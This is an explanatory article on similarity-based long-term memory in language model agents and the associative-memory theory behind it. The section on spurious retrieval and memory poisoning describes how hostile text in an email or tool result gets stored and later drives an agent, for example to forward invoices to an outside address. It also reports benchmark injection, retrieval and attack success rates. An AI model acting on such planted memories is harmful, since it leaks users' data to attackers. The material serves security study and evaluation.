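# False retrieval and poisoning in the similarity-based memory of language model agents

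## What is similarity-based memory, and in what ways can it fail?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it should take into account must be in its input, which can be no longer than the model's context window. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model agent as a system whose core decision module is a language model that plans, calls tools and adapts its next actions to what it observes. Agents book travel, answer email and repair software, and one agent may work for the same person for months.

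Months of work do not fit in a context window, so developers attach a long-term memory, a store outside the model that persists between sessions. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as the ability to persist, organize and selectively recall information across interactions. Selection is the hard part, because a year of conversations may leave thousands of records, of which two or three are relevant to today's request. Similarity-based memory represents every record and every request as a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together, and it returns the records closest to the request. Hopfield networks, the classical model of associative memory, also recalled information from similar cues, decades before language models.

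### One record, from conversation to answer

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, write the whole cycle in two lines. Let $M_t$ be the content of the memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request in that session and $\tau_t$ the full transcript of it. Then

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

The retrieval operation $\rho$ runs before the session and returns remembered text $c_t$. The agent uses $c_t$ along with the request, and afterwards the write operation $U$ updates the store.

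Suppose a traveller tells a booking agent in passing that peanuts are out because of an allergy.

**Writing.** After the session, a language model reads the transcript and extracts the sentence "The user is allergic to peanuts." AgentCore Memory, a commercial service from Amazon, runs this extraction in the background and then reconciles the new record with existing ones in a consolidation step. An embedding model converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning, and a vector store (a database that holds embeddings and finds the nearest ones) saves it. The embedding is the record's key, which later queries have to match, and the sentence is its value, the content that comes back. One value can have several keys. Claude-Mem, an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can index a note's narrative and each of its facts as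 separate vectors that all lead to the same database entry, according to *MemDev-Bench* (2026).

**Retrieving.** Weeks later the traveller asks for a meal on a flight. The embedding model turns this request into a vector $q$, and the store compares it with the keys. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between $q$ and a key $k$:

$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert}.$$

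The cosine similarity of two vectors *q* and *k* is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Google's Memory Bank instead sorts memories by Euclidean distance, according to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*. If all the vectors have length 1, both measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(q,k)$.

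Systems also differ in where the query comes from. The MemoryDojo agents search automatically, using the user's request as the query. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tests agents on questions about models of buildings, and in its vector-memory set-up the agent writes its own queries for a search tool. The agent can therefore miss a stored record because it never ran a search that would find it.

To use the memory, the software places the sentence about peanuts in the model's input. The model may or may not then order a suitable meal. Remembered text is ordinary input, so the model can fail to act on it, and a high similarity score doesn't mean the text is true.

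### How many records come back

Memory systems commonly use one of two rules to choose which records to return. Top-k retrieval returns the k closest records, however far away they are. Memory Bank's similarity search works this way, with k set to 3 by default, and AWS's *RetrieveMemoryRecords* lists a topK setting for the Amazon service. Threshold retrieval returns every record whose similarity to the query exceeds a fixed value.

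The following store has four records. The similarities are invented.

| Record | "When does my flight to Oslo leave?" | "Order me a meal for the flight." | "How do I turn a PDF into a Word file?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The flight to Oslo leaves at 07:40 on 14 May. | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| B. The user prefers aisle seats. | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| C. The user is allergic to peanuts. | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
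| D. The user's sister lives in Bergen. | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

With k = 2, the question about the flight retrieves A and B, which is fine because one contains the answer and the other is harmless. The question about the PDF also retrieves A and B. Neither has anything to do with PDFs, and their scores are only 0.21 and 0.19, but top-k selects by rank alone, so it returns two records whenever the store holds at least two. The meal request retrieves A and B as well. The allergy, the only record that matters for that request, ranks third and is not retrieved.

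With a threshold of 0.6, the search correctly returns nothing for the PDF question and only the right record for the flight question. For the meal question, it returns the departure time but not the allergy, and at 0.7 it returns nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 adds the allergy, but the search then also returns the aisle seat and the sister in Bergen for the flight question. No threshold works for all three questions, because the allergy scores 0.46 on the meal question and the sister scores 0.47 on the flight question, so any threshold low enough to include the allergy also includes the sister. A system can combine the rules by taking at most k records above a minimum score. This limits the excess, but it doesn't correct the order when a relevant record ranks below irrelevant ones. The ranking can be wrong because cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, while the agent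 needs to know whether one is useful for the other.

### What the stores contain

The same machinery serves at least four purposes.

A document store holds texts that people wrote for other reasons, such as manuals, contracts or web pages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages from the store and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The Claude app does this for a user's project files once they approach the limit of the context window, according to Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, class such stores as explicit memory and use "agentic memory" only for structures that an agent maintains across its own interactions.

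A bank of past experience belongs to that second class. It holds records of earlier tasks so that an agent facing a similar task can reuse what worked. Typically, the key is an embedding of the task and the value is an account of how the agent handled it. AgentCore Memory has an option of this type. Classmethod's *I tried the newly added long-term memory strategy "Episodic memory"* explains that it writes a record only after it detects that an episode is complete, then analyses several episodes together to derive reflections.

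Stores of user facts hold short statements like the four in the table, and they usually keep each user's records separate. Memory Bank, for instance, searches only memories whose scope exactly matches the request's, so one customer's query cannot retrieve a record of another's allergy.

A semantic cache saves money by reusing old answers instead of calling the model. It stores past questions as keys and their answers as values, and when a new question is similar enough to a stored one, it returns the stored answer. The cache has to use a similarity threshold because plain top-k retrieval always returns the nearest entries, however dissimilar, so every new question would get an old answer.

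### Which agents work this way in 2026

Many of the best-known agents use similarity-based memory only in part or not at all. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of the July 2026 versions of eleven production agents, nearly all of them for programming, and found that none relies on embeddings as its primary memory. OpenAI's Codex extracts memories from past sessions and has a sub-agent consolidate them into files. Google's Gemini CLI also extracts memories from past sessions, but puts them in an inbox where the user approves or rejects them. Hermes, an open-source agent, keeps two notes files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and searches old conversations by keyword. It uses embeddings only through optional plugins.

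Barbaste and colleagues had to work from a circulated snapshot of Claude Code's source, but their description matches Anthropic's documentation. According to *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent writes its notes in plain Markdown files. Each session starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit is reached first, and the model opens other files when it needs them.

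OpenClaw, an agent that people reach through chat channels, also keeps its memory in Markdown files, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a tool that searches those files with a mix of vector and keyword search. Users can also add a vector index to a file-based agent, for example with Claude-Mem.

Some evidence suggests that the file-based agents lose little by this. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared vector retrieval with grep, a standard tool that finds exact strings, on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the results went straight into the model's input, grep gave higher accuracy for every combination of agent and model. The paper restricts the finding to this kind of question, where a keyword search has many names and dates to match. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) reports a smaller test, with 152 questions about one conversation of 419 turns. It compared giving the model the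 entire conversation with using Mem0, a popular library that extracts facts and retrieves them by similarity. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, Mem0 scored 78% and the full conversation 74%. With Claude Opus 5.5 the two tied at 95%, and building Mem0's store cost $25.88, against $17.84 for answering every question from the full text. A single run on one conversation is too little evidence to show whether the four-point gap is real, but the cost difference is large. Peng calculates that Mem0's store would pay for itself after 596 questions on the same history.

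That calculation also suggests that similarity search will persist in services where many queries share a long history and in collections too big to read or scan. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) generally favors plain files but acknowledges that massive document collections need an index beyond simple grep. Google's and Amazon's cloud memory services both retrieve by similarity or semantic query. Consumer assistants vary in their approach. The Claude app saves facts about the user as a list of topics and separately searches past chats with RAG, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT uses a background process to synthesize a picture of the user from chat history, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*.

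Experiments on vector retrieval therefore apply directly to the cloud services, libraries such as Mem0, RAG over documents and hybrids like OpenClaw's. They have little bearing on a notes file that loads in full at every start. Loading such a file involves no query, so it cannot return the wrong record for one, but a hostile line in the file reaches the model every time. Letta, a memory system, is somewhat similar because it keeps a core block of text permanently in the input. In MemoryDojo's task sequences of up to 60 sessions, hostile text came back less and less often in most of the other systems, but in Letta it kept coming back more than half the time.

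### Two failures and three rates

Spurious retrieval, or false triggering, occurs when the agent retrieves a record that is irrelevant to the query, with no adversary involved. The departure time retrieved for the PDF question is a mild case. In memory poisoning, an adversary deliberately causes the agent to store content that will later mislead it. The adversary often needs no access to the store, because the agent may save what it reads in an email or a web page. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the false preference may keep leaking them long after the email has left its context window.

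Spurious retrieval and poisoning look alike during retrieval, because the store compares vectors and has no information about who wrote a record or why. But they need different remedies. A better relevance filter would reduce spurious retrieval but could leave poisoning unaffected, since a planted record about invoices is relevant to a request about invoices.

A poisoned record does harm only if it gets into the store, is later retrieved, and then changes what the agent does. The injection, retrieval and attack success rates measure how often each of these happens. Yang and colleagues measured all three on 93 sequences totalling 802 tasks, covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Hostile text appeared once, in a tool result in the first session, and the agents (running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) then carried on with ordinary tasks. The injection rates in the first column are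 on the high side, because the language model that judged whether the text had reached the store also counted paraphrases and fragments.

| Memory system | Injection: share of sequences | Retrieval: share of later tasks | Attack: share of later tasks | Attack on at least one later task: share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
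| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |

Mem0 and Graphiti reach the same 8% for different reasons. Mem0's extraction step loses the hostile text in about four sequences out of ten, but when the text survives, it is retrieved for roughly nine in ten later tasks (57 divided by 61, if the sequences are of similar length). Graphiti stores almost everything, but its search returns short facts about relations between entities instead of the full episodes. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store contained the hostile text word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. Someone who knew only the 8% could not tell which part of either system provided the protection, or which later software change might remove it.

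Agents do not always act on the hostile text they retrieve. When the text was retrieved, they acted on it in about 23% of cases with four of the memory systems and in 14% with Mem0. When the researchers refined the hostile texts against each memory system, Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals that led to action rose from 24% to 64%. An evaluation that measured only retrieval would have missed most of this change.

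The denominator of an attack success rate matters as much as the stage. For A-MEM, the attack succeeded on 21% of later tasks and at least once in 46% of sequences. It also succeeded in 25% of the sessions in which the agent first read the text, before memory played any part. A paper could report any of these as its "attack success rate", so two papers' rates are comparable only if both counted the same thing.

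Spurious retrieval should likewise be distinguished from its effect on the output, although no adversary is involved. If the model ignores a stray record about aisle seats, the record only adds a little expense and takes up a little of the model's attention. How often models ignore such records depends on the model and can't be determined from similarity scores. In a semantic cache, the model has no chance to ignore the record, because the cache returns it directly to the user as the answer.

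## What limits did the theory of associative memory find?

A vector store keeps each record separately. The associative memories that physicists and neuroscientists studied from the 1970s onward instead add all their records together in one set of connection strengths, so no connection strength belongs to only one memory. Most of the classical limits result from this sharing.

The standard model of associative memory comes from the physicist John Hopfield's 1982 paper, *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. Hopfield wanted a memory that could return a complete bibliographic reference from one author's surname and the year, even with the surname misspelt. He proposed making each memory a resting state of a physical system. The cue sets the starting state, and the system then changes until it comes to rest, ideally at the memory most like the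 cue.

### Storing and recalling a pattern

A Hopfield network has $N$ neurons, each in state +1 or −1. A pattern is a list of $N$ such values that the network should store. Hopfield used 0 and 1, but most later work uses ±1, which simplifies the formulas and, by Hopfield's estimate, doubles how much the network can store at a given accuracy.

To store $P$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^P$, the Hebbian rule sets the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ to

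$$w_{ij} = \frac{\xi_i^1 \xi_j^1 + \xi_i^2 \xi_j^2 + \dots + \xi_i^P \xi_j^P}{N}.$$

No neuron is connected to itself. Two neurons that have the same sign in most patterns get a positive connection, and two that usually differ get a negative one. The rule is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that nerve cells that are active together become more strongly connected. Storing another pattern adjusts the existing connections without adding new ones.

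For recall, the cue supplies the initial states $s_1, \dots, s_N$. The network then picks one neuron at a time, computes its input

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, s_j,$$

and sets $s_i$ to the sign of that input. It continues until no neuron changes.

The textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* gives an example with four neurons and one stored pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1). The cue (−1, −1, −1, 1) differs from the pattern only in its first value. The first neuron's connections to the other three are −¼, −¼ and ¼, so its input is ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = ¾. This is positive, so the neuron switches to +1. Every neuron's value now has the same sign as its input, and the network has recovered the pattern.

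Hopfield proved that this process always stops by giving every state an energy:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

When neuron $i$ switches, the energy changes by $2 s_i h_i$, where $s_i$ is the old value. A neuron switches only if its value and its input have opposite signs. This makes the product negative, so every switch lowers the energy. In the example, the energy falls from 0 to −1.5. The network has finitely many states and its energy never rises, so it must end in a local minimum. Such a minimum is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin.

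The proof requires connections that are the same in both directions and neurons that update one at a time. If all the neurons update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever. Even when the proof applies, it guarantees only that the network reaches some minimum, which may not be the right memory or any memory at all.

To see where the minima lie, it helps to measure how closely a state matches each pattern. The overlap

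$$m^{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \xi_i^{\mu} s_i$$

is 1 for a perfect match, close to 0 for an unrelated state and −1 for a state with every sign reversed. Apart from a constant, the energy equals $-\frac{N}{2}\sum_\mu (m^\mu)^2$, so it is low wherever the state has a large overlap with some pattern. With few patterns, the basins can be wide. In a simulation by Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, a network of 400 neurons held 18 random patterns and recovered one of them perfectly from a cue in which 28% of the values were wrong.

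### Signal and crosstalk

Interference is the failure to recall one memory because similar ones compete with it. In a Hopfield network, even random patterns compete a little, because they resemble one another slightly by chance. Start the network exactly at pattern 1 and compute the input to one neuron:

$$h_i \approx \xi_i^1 + \sum_{\mu=2}^{P} \xi_i^{\mu}\, m^{\mu}.$$

The first term is the signal, which has size 1 and always the correct sign. The sum is the crosstalk, the combined contribution of all the other patterns. Here $m^\mu$ is the overlap between pattern $\mu$ and pattern 1. For random patterns, this overlap is an average of $N$ random signs, so it has mean 0 and variance $1/N$. The crosstalk adds $P-1$ such terms, so its variance is about $P/N$, and with many terms its distribution is close to normal.

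A neuron switches to the wrong value if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1. The probability of this is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{N/P}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $P = 138$, the variance is 0.138 and the standard deviation 0.37. An error therefore requires crosstalk 2.7 standard deviations from its mean, in the wrong direction, which happens for about 0.36% of neurons, or three or four out of 1,000. With 50 patterns, the figure is about four in a million. With 200, it is 1.3%.

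These numbers describe only the first update. Each wrong neuron then sends a wrong value to all the others, which can cause more errors. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where this ends, using methods that physicists had developed for disordered magnets. For very large networks with $\alpha = P/N$, the overlap $m$ between the final state and the stored pattern satisfies

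$$m = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function and $r$ is the factor by which feedback multiplies the variance of the crosstalk. At $\alpha = 0.138$, the solution is $m = 0.967$, so about 1.6% of the neurons end up wrong. The equations put $r$ at about 1.5 there. Feedback has raised the variance from 0.138 to roughly 0.21, and a network of 1,000 neurons would finish with about 16 errors instead of the three or four after one step.

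Above 0.138, the only solution is $m = 0$. Errors weaken the signal and strengthen the crosstalk faster than the network can correct them. Recall therefore fails abruptly as the memory fills. Just below the limit, more than 98% of the values are right, but just above it, the theory predicts a final state unrelated to the pattern.

### One network, three capacities

Hopfield had found nearly the same limit by simulation. With 100 neurons and five random patterns, the patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended in quite different states. He concluded that a network of $N$ neurons can hold about $0.15N$ patterns before errors become severe.

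*The Capacity of the Hopfield Associative Memory* (McEliece, Posner and colleagues, 1987) used coding theory to obtain a much lower limit, $N/(2\ln N)$, for a network that must recover most of the patterns exactly. *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) also gives the limit when every pattern must be stable at the same time, which is half as large.

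| What counts as success | Limit | Patterns in 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The network settles close to the pattern, with at most about 1.6% of values wrong | $0.138N$ | 138 |
| Most patterns come back without any error | $N/(2\ln N)$ | 72 |
| All patterns come back without any error | $N/(4\ln N)$ | 36 |

Amit and colleagues showed that the first two rows are consistent. For small $\alpha$, their theory gives the average number of wrong values per pattern as

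$$N\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}}\; e^{-1/(2\alpha)}.$$

With 72 patterns in 1,000 neurons, this comes to about 0.1, so roughly nine patterns in ten should be perfect. The logarithm appears because every neuron must be right for a pattern to be perfect, and a larger network has more neurons that could be wrong. In a network of a million neurons, the limit for recalling most patterns perfectly is about 36,000, or 3.6% of $N$, compared with 7.2% in a network of 1,000. If some errors are allowed, the limit is 13.8% of $N$ for any network size.

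Later corrections have barely changed the figure of 0.138. Amit and colleagues relied on a simplifying assumption, replica symmetry, which they knew to be wrong at zero temperature, and they expected the true limit to be slightly higher. Dehghani reports that corrected calculations raised it from 0.1379 to 0.1382.

This limit applies to the Hebbian rule and to random patterns with equal numbers of +1 and −1, not to associative memory in general. Patterns that are exactly orthogonal produce almost no crosstalk, and other storage rules can approach $P = N$ by suitable criteria. Real data are usually less favourable than random patterns because many items resemble each other.

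### Spurious states

Some minima of the energy match no stored pattern. The simplest of these spurious states is a stored pattern with all its signs reversed. Reversal turns an overlap of 1 into −1, and since the energy depends on the square of the overlap, the reversed pattern is as deep a minimum as the original. In the four-neuron example, the cue (−1, 1, −1, −1) has three wrong values and leads to (−1, 1, 1, −1), the reverse of the stored pattern.

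Mixtures are more interesting. Take three random patterns and form a new state by majority vote, so that each neuron gets the sign it has in at least two of the three. The result disagrees with pattern 1 only where patterns 2 and 3 agree with each other and differ from pattern 1, which happens for a quarter of the neurons. Its overlap with pattern 1 is therefore ¾ − ¼ = ½, and by symmetry it has the same overlap with the other two. The energy of the mixture is

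$$-\frac{N}{2}\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\right) = -\frac{3N}{8},$$

which is higher than the $-N/2$ of a stored pattern. But the mixture can still be a local minimum. Each of the three patterns contributes to a neuron's input with weight ½, so the input has the same sign as the majority and the neuron stays as it is. A network in this state has come to rest on something that it never stored and that is 75% correct for three different memories.

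Only odd numbers of patterns produce such mixtures, because a majority vote among an even number can tie. If each pattern can also be included with its signs reversed, 20 stored patterns have 9,120 three-way mixtures.

Mixtures are also fragile. Where the three patterns split two to one, the neuron's input has a signal of only ½, compared with 1 for a pure pattern. Half the signal should withstand about a quarter of the crosstalk variance, and a quarter of 0.138 is 0.035. This rough estimate is close to the result of Amit and colleagues, who found that three-way mixtures are stable only below about $0.03N$ patterns. A designer can also remove mixtures while keeping the memories by adding random noise to the updates.

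As the memory fills, spin-glass states, named after a kind of disordered magnet, become the dominant type. They have no substantial overlap with any one pattern and arise from small chance overlaps with all of them at once. Below $0.051N$ patterns, the stored memories are the deepest energy minima in the network. Between $0.051N$ and $0.138N$, the spin-glass states are deeper, and the memories remain stable only because high energy barriers surround them. A good cue still retrieves the right memory in this range because it starts the network inside that memory's basin.

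Hopfield measured how often a network fails to retrieve a stored pattern. He stored five patterns in 30 neurons and started from random states, the hardest case because the cue contains no information about the patterns. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its reverse, 10% in a stable state with no obvious meaning, and 5% very near a stored pattern. The network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time when the cue differed from it in at most five of the 30 values, but only 20% of the time when 12 values differed.

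A random cue should probably retrieve nothing, but the basic network can't do that because it always settles into some stable state, much as top-k retrieval always returns $k$ records. Hopfield addressed this by raising the threshold that a neuron's input must exceed for the neuron to become active. The state with every neuron inactive then becomes an attractor too, and cues that resemble no memory lead to it. He interpreted that state as a positive sign that the cue is unfamiliar.

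### Similar patterns and overload

The formulas so far assume random patterns, which differ in about half of their values. Suppose instead that patterns 1 and 2 are similar, with an overlap of $c$, and that the network starts at pattern 1. Pattern 2 then raises the signal to $1 + c$ at neurons where the two patterns agree and lowers it to $1 - c$ where they differ. The signal is therefore weakest at the neurons that distinguish the two memories.

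Hopfield tested this with 100 neurons and eight patterns. Seven were random, and the eighth differed from one of them in only 30, 20 or 10 places. The other six patterns produce crosstalk with a variance of about 0.06, so the ±1 version of the network should make the following errors in its first step.

| Places in which the two patterns differ | Signal at those places | Chance of an error at each | What Hopfield saw |
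|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.7% | Both memories usually stable |
| 20 | 0.4 | 5% | Two separate minima, but displaced |
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | Often a single merged minimum |

His own network used 0 and 1, which makes the crosstalk larger relative to the signal, so its error rates would have been somewhat higher, but the trend is the same. These errors occur with only eight patterns in 100 neurons, well under the limit of $0.138N$.

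Storing too many patterns causes a more general failure. Because the patterns share the same connections, each new one adds crosstalk to all the old ones equally, so a network that exceeds its capacity loses everything it holds, not just the latest additions. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 neurons, none of them was stable. The network could usually still recognise a pattern it could no longer recall, because unfamiliar cues made the neurons change faster at first than familiar ones did.

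Hopfield also described a way to avoid the collapse. If each connection can take only whole-number values from −3 to 3, and the network ignores any change that would go beyond that range, new patterns gradually overwrite old ones. The network retains recent memories with slightly more noise.

A similar progression occurs in some modern networks that learn from data. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained diffusion models, a common type of image generator, on sets of images of increasing size. With small sets, the training images were minima of the model's energy, and the model reproduced them. Once a set exceeded the model's capacity, spurious minima appeared that matched no training image. With still more images, these gave way to a continuous range of low-energy states, from which the model generated new pictures. The share of spurious images peaked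 between memorization and generalization. Spurious states can therefore be an early sign of useful learning in a generator, though they are errors in a memory that should return exactly what it stored.

### Sharper energies

In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Krotov and Hopfield attributed the classical limit to an energy that falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the overlap before division by $N$ is 1,000 for the correct pattern and typically about 32 for an unrelated one. The classical energy squares these numbers, giving a million and about a thousand, so a thousand unrelated patterns together contribute as much as the correct one. Cubing them would give a billion and about 32,000.

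Krotov and Hopfield therefore replaced the square with a general function $F$:

$$E = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} F\!\left(\sum_{i} \xi_i^{\mu} s_i\right).$$

With $F(x) = x^2$, this is the classical network apart from a constant and a change of scale. With $F(x) = x^n$ for a larger $n$, it is a dense associative memory. At each update, a neuron takes whichever of its two possible values gives the lower energy.

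The capacity follows from the same comparison of signal and crosstalk. Start at a stored pattern and switch one neuron. The correct pattern's contribution changes by

$$N^n - (N-2)^n \approx 2n N^{n-1},$$

which is the signal. According to Dehghani's derivation, the crosstalk from $P$ random patterns has variance $4n^2 P\,(2n-3)!!\,N^{n-1}$, where the double factorial is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. Dividing the square of the signal by this variance gives

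$$\frac{N^{n-1}}{P\,(2n-3)!!}.$$

The error rate depends only on this ratio, so at a fixed error rate $P$ can grow in proportion to $N^{n-1}$. A requirement of no errors at all again costs a logarithm, and the limit becomes $N^{n-1}/\big(2(2n-3)!!\ln N\big)$. For 1,000 neurons, with the 0.5% error rate that Krotov and Hopfield used as an example, the formulas give these capacities:

| Energy function | Patterns, with 0.5% of values wrong after one step | Patterns, with no errors |
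|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 150 | 72 |
| $x^3$ | 50,000 | 24,000 |
| $x^4$ | 10 million | 4.8 million |

The first entry is above 138 because the calculation stops after one step and leaves out feedback.

A dense memory needs more storage than a classical network to reach this capacity. A classical network of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 connections however many patterns it holds, and ten million patterns of 1,000 values each contain far more information than half a million numbers of ordinary precision can record. A dense memory must therefore either keep a copy of every pattern or have a separate weight for every group of $n$ neurons. Keeping copies effectively abandons the shared connections that defined the classical model. Krotov and Hopfield later showed that adding a second layer of neurons, with ordinary pairwise connections, can produce the same energy.

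Sharper energies also help separate similar patterns. Where two patterns with overlap $c$ differ, the competing pattern cancels a fraction $c^{\,n-1}$ of the signal. For an overlap of 0.8, as in Hopfield's hardest test, the remaining signal is 20% when $n = 2$, 36% when $n = 3$ and 87% when $n = 10$. But as $c$ approaches 1, the remaining signal goes to zero for any fixed $n$.

Demircigil and colleagues then used an exponential function for $F$. The correct pattern contributes $e^N$, and the number of random patterns the memory can hold grows exponentially with $N$. Dehghani writes that these patterns are stable when $P \sim e^{cN}$ with $c$ below $\tfrac12\ln 2$, which allows up to about $2^{N/2}$ patterns. For 100 neurons, that is around $10^{15}$, which is also roughly the number at which random lists of 100 signs begin to contain exact duplicates.

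No associative memory can do better than exponential growth if it is also to correct errors. Chou (1987), in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory is Exponential*, proved this by asking how many non-overlapping spheres fit into the space of possible cues. If the memory must recover a pattern when a fraction $\delta$ of the cue is wrong, its capacity can grow no faster than $2^{(1-h(\delta))N}$, where

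$$h(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

This is a growth rate for large $N$, but applying it to 100 neurons illustrates the trade-off. Correcting 10% errors leaves room for about $10^{16}$ patterns, and correcting 25% errors for fewer than half a million. Wider basins take up more space, so a memory that tolerates poorer cues must hold fewer patterns.

### Continuous patterns and metastable states

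Ramsauer and colleagues (2021), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, extended the exponential memory from lists of signs to vectors of ordinary numbers. In Dehghani's notation, the energy of a state $x$ is

$$E(x) = \frac12\lVert x\rVert^2 - \frac1\beta \log\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} e^{\beta\, \xi^\mu \cdot x},$$

and one step of recall replaces $x$ with a weighted average of the stored patterns:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \sum_{\mu} p_\mu\, \xi^\mu, \qquad p_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\,\xi^\mu\cdot x}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\,\xi^\nu\cdot x}}.$$

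The weights are positive and add up to 1. The number $\beta$ controls how unequal they are: when it is large, nearly all the weight goes to the pattern that best matches $x$, and when it is small, the weight spreads over many patterns. (If the keys and values are both the stored patterns, the same formula describes attention, the operation by which language models combine information from different parts of their input.)

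The exponential capacity depends on the patterns being far enough apart. Define the separation of a pattern as

$$\Delta = \xi^\mu\cdot\xi^\mu - \max_{\nu\neq\mu}\, \xi^\mu\cdot\xi^\nu,$$

the gap between its match with itself and its match with its closest competitor. If recall starts at $\xi^\mu$, each competitor has at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ times the weight of the correct pattern. All $P - 1$ of them together are sure to get less than 1% of the total if

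$$\beta\Delta > \ln\big(99\,(P-1)\big).$$

For 1,000 patterns, the right-hand side is 11.5, and for a million it is 18.4. Storing a thousand times as many patterns therefore requires only 60% more separation or a 60% higher $\beta$. This logarithmic growth is why the capacity is exponential. Random high-dimensional vectors satisfy the condition easily because almost all of them are nearly at right angles to each other. Dehghani cautions that the result doesn't extend to arbitrary data, since correlated patterns can merge.

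When patterns are too close together, recall can settle on an average of them, called a metastable state. For example, take (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and a third pattern (0, 0, 1) at right angles to both. Let $\beta = 10$. If recall starts exactly at the first pattern, the first step gives it 60% of the weight and the second pattern 40%. After a few more steps, the weights are nearly equal and the state is almost exactly (0.7, 0.7, 0), halfway between the two. The memory can't return either of them, even from a perfect cue. But if recall starts at the third pattern, that pattern keeps 99.99% of the weight.

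For two vectors of length 1 that are far from all the others, the update rule gives a simple condition for when they have separate attractors:

$$\beta > \frac{2}{1-\cos(\xi^1,\xi^2)}.$$

If two patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.96, $\beta$ must be above 50. With $\beta = 100$, recall that starts at the first pattern settles with about 98% of the weight on that pattern. At a similarity of 0.99, $\beta$ must be above 200, even if the memory contains only those two patterns.

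## Do the same limits apply to a vector store?

A vector store keeps its records separate, so it does not have the Hopfield network's sudden collapse or spurious mixtures. Similar records still compete, however. A vector store also has a limit of its own, because the length of its vectors restricts which combinations of records a single search can return.

### From Hopfield network to nearest-neighbour search

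Attention takes the same kind of weighted average as the modern Hopfield network, but with separate keys and values. For a query $q$, keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, its output is

$$\sum_i p_i\, v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_j}}.$$

These weights are the softmax of the similarities. If every value equals its key, the formula is exactly one update of the network, with $q$ as the cue. Language models typically set $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in each vector, and learn how to turn each piece of text into a query, a key and a value.

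$\beta$ sets how sharply the weighting favors more similar records. If one record's similarity exceeds another's by $g$, its weight is $e^{\beta g}$ times as large. Suppose records A, B and C have similarities of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.30 to a query.

| Sharpness $\beta$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| 8 | 53% | 46% | 1% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Limit as $\beta$ grows | 100% | 0% | 0% |

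The output is an almost equal blend of A and B at a sharpness of 8, and nearly pure A at 200. As the sharpness $\beta$ grows without limit, the weight of every record that scores below the best one approaches zero, and the output approaches the value of the nearest record. Nearest-neighbour search is therefore the limiting case of attention and of the Hopfield update. Repeating the Hopfield update changes nothing in this limit, because the first update returns a stored vector, and the closest match to a stored vector of length 1 is that vector itself.

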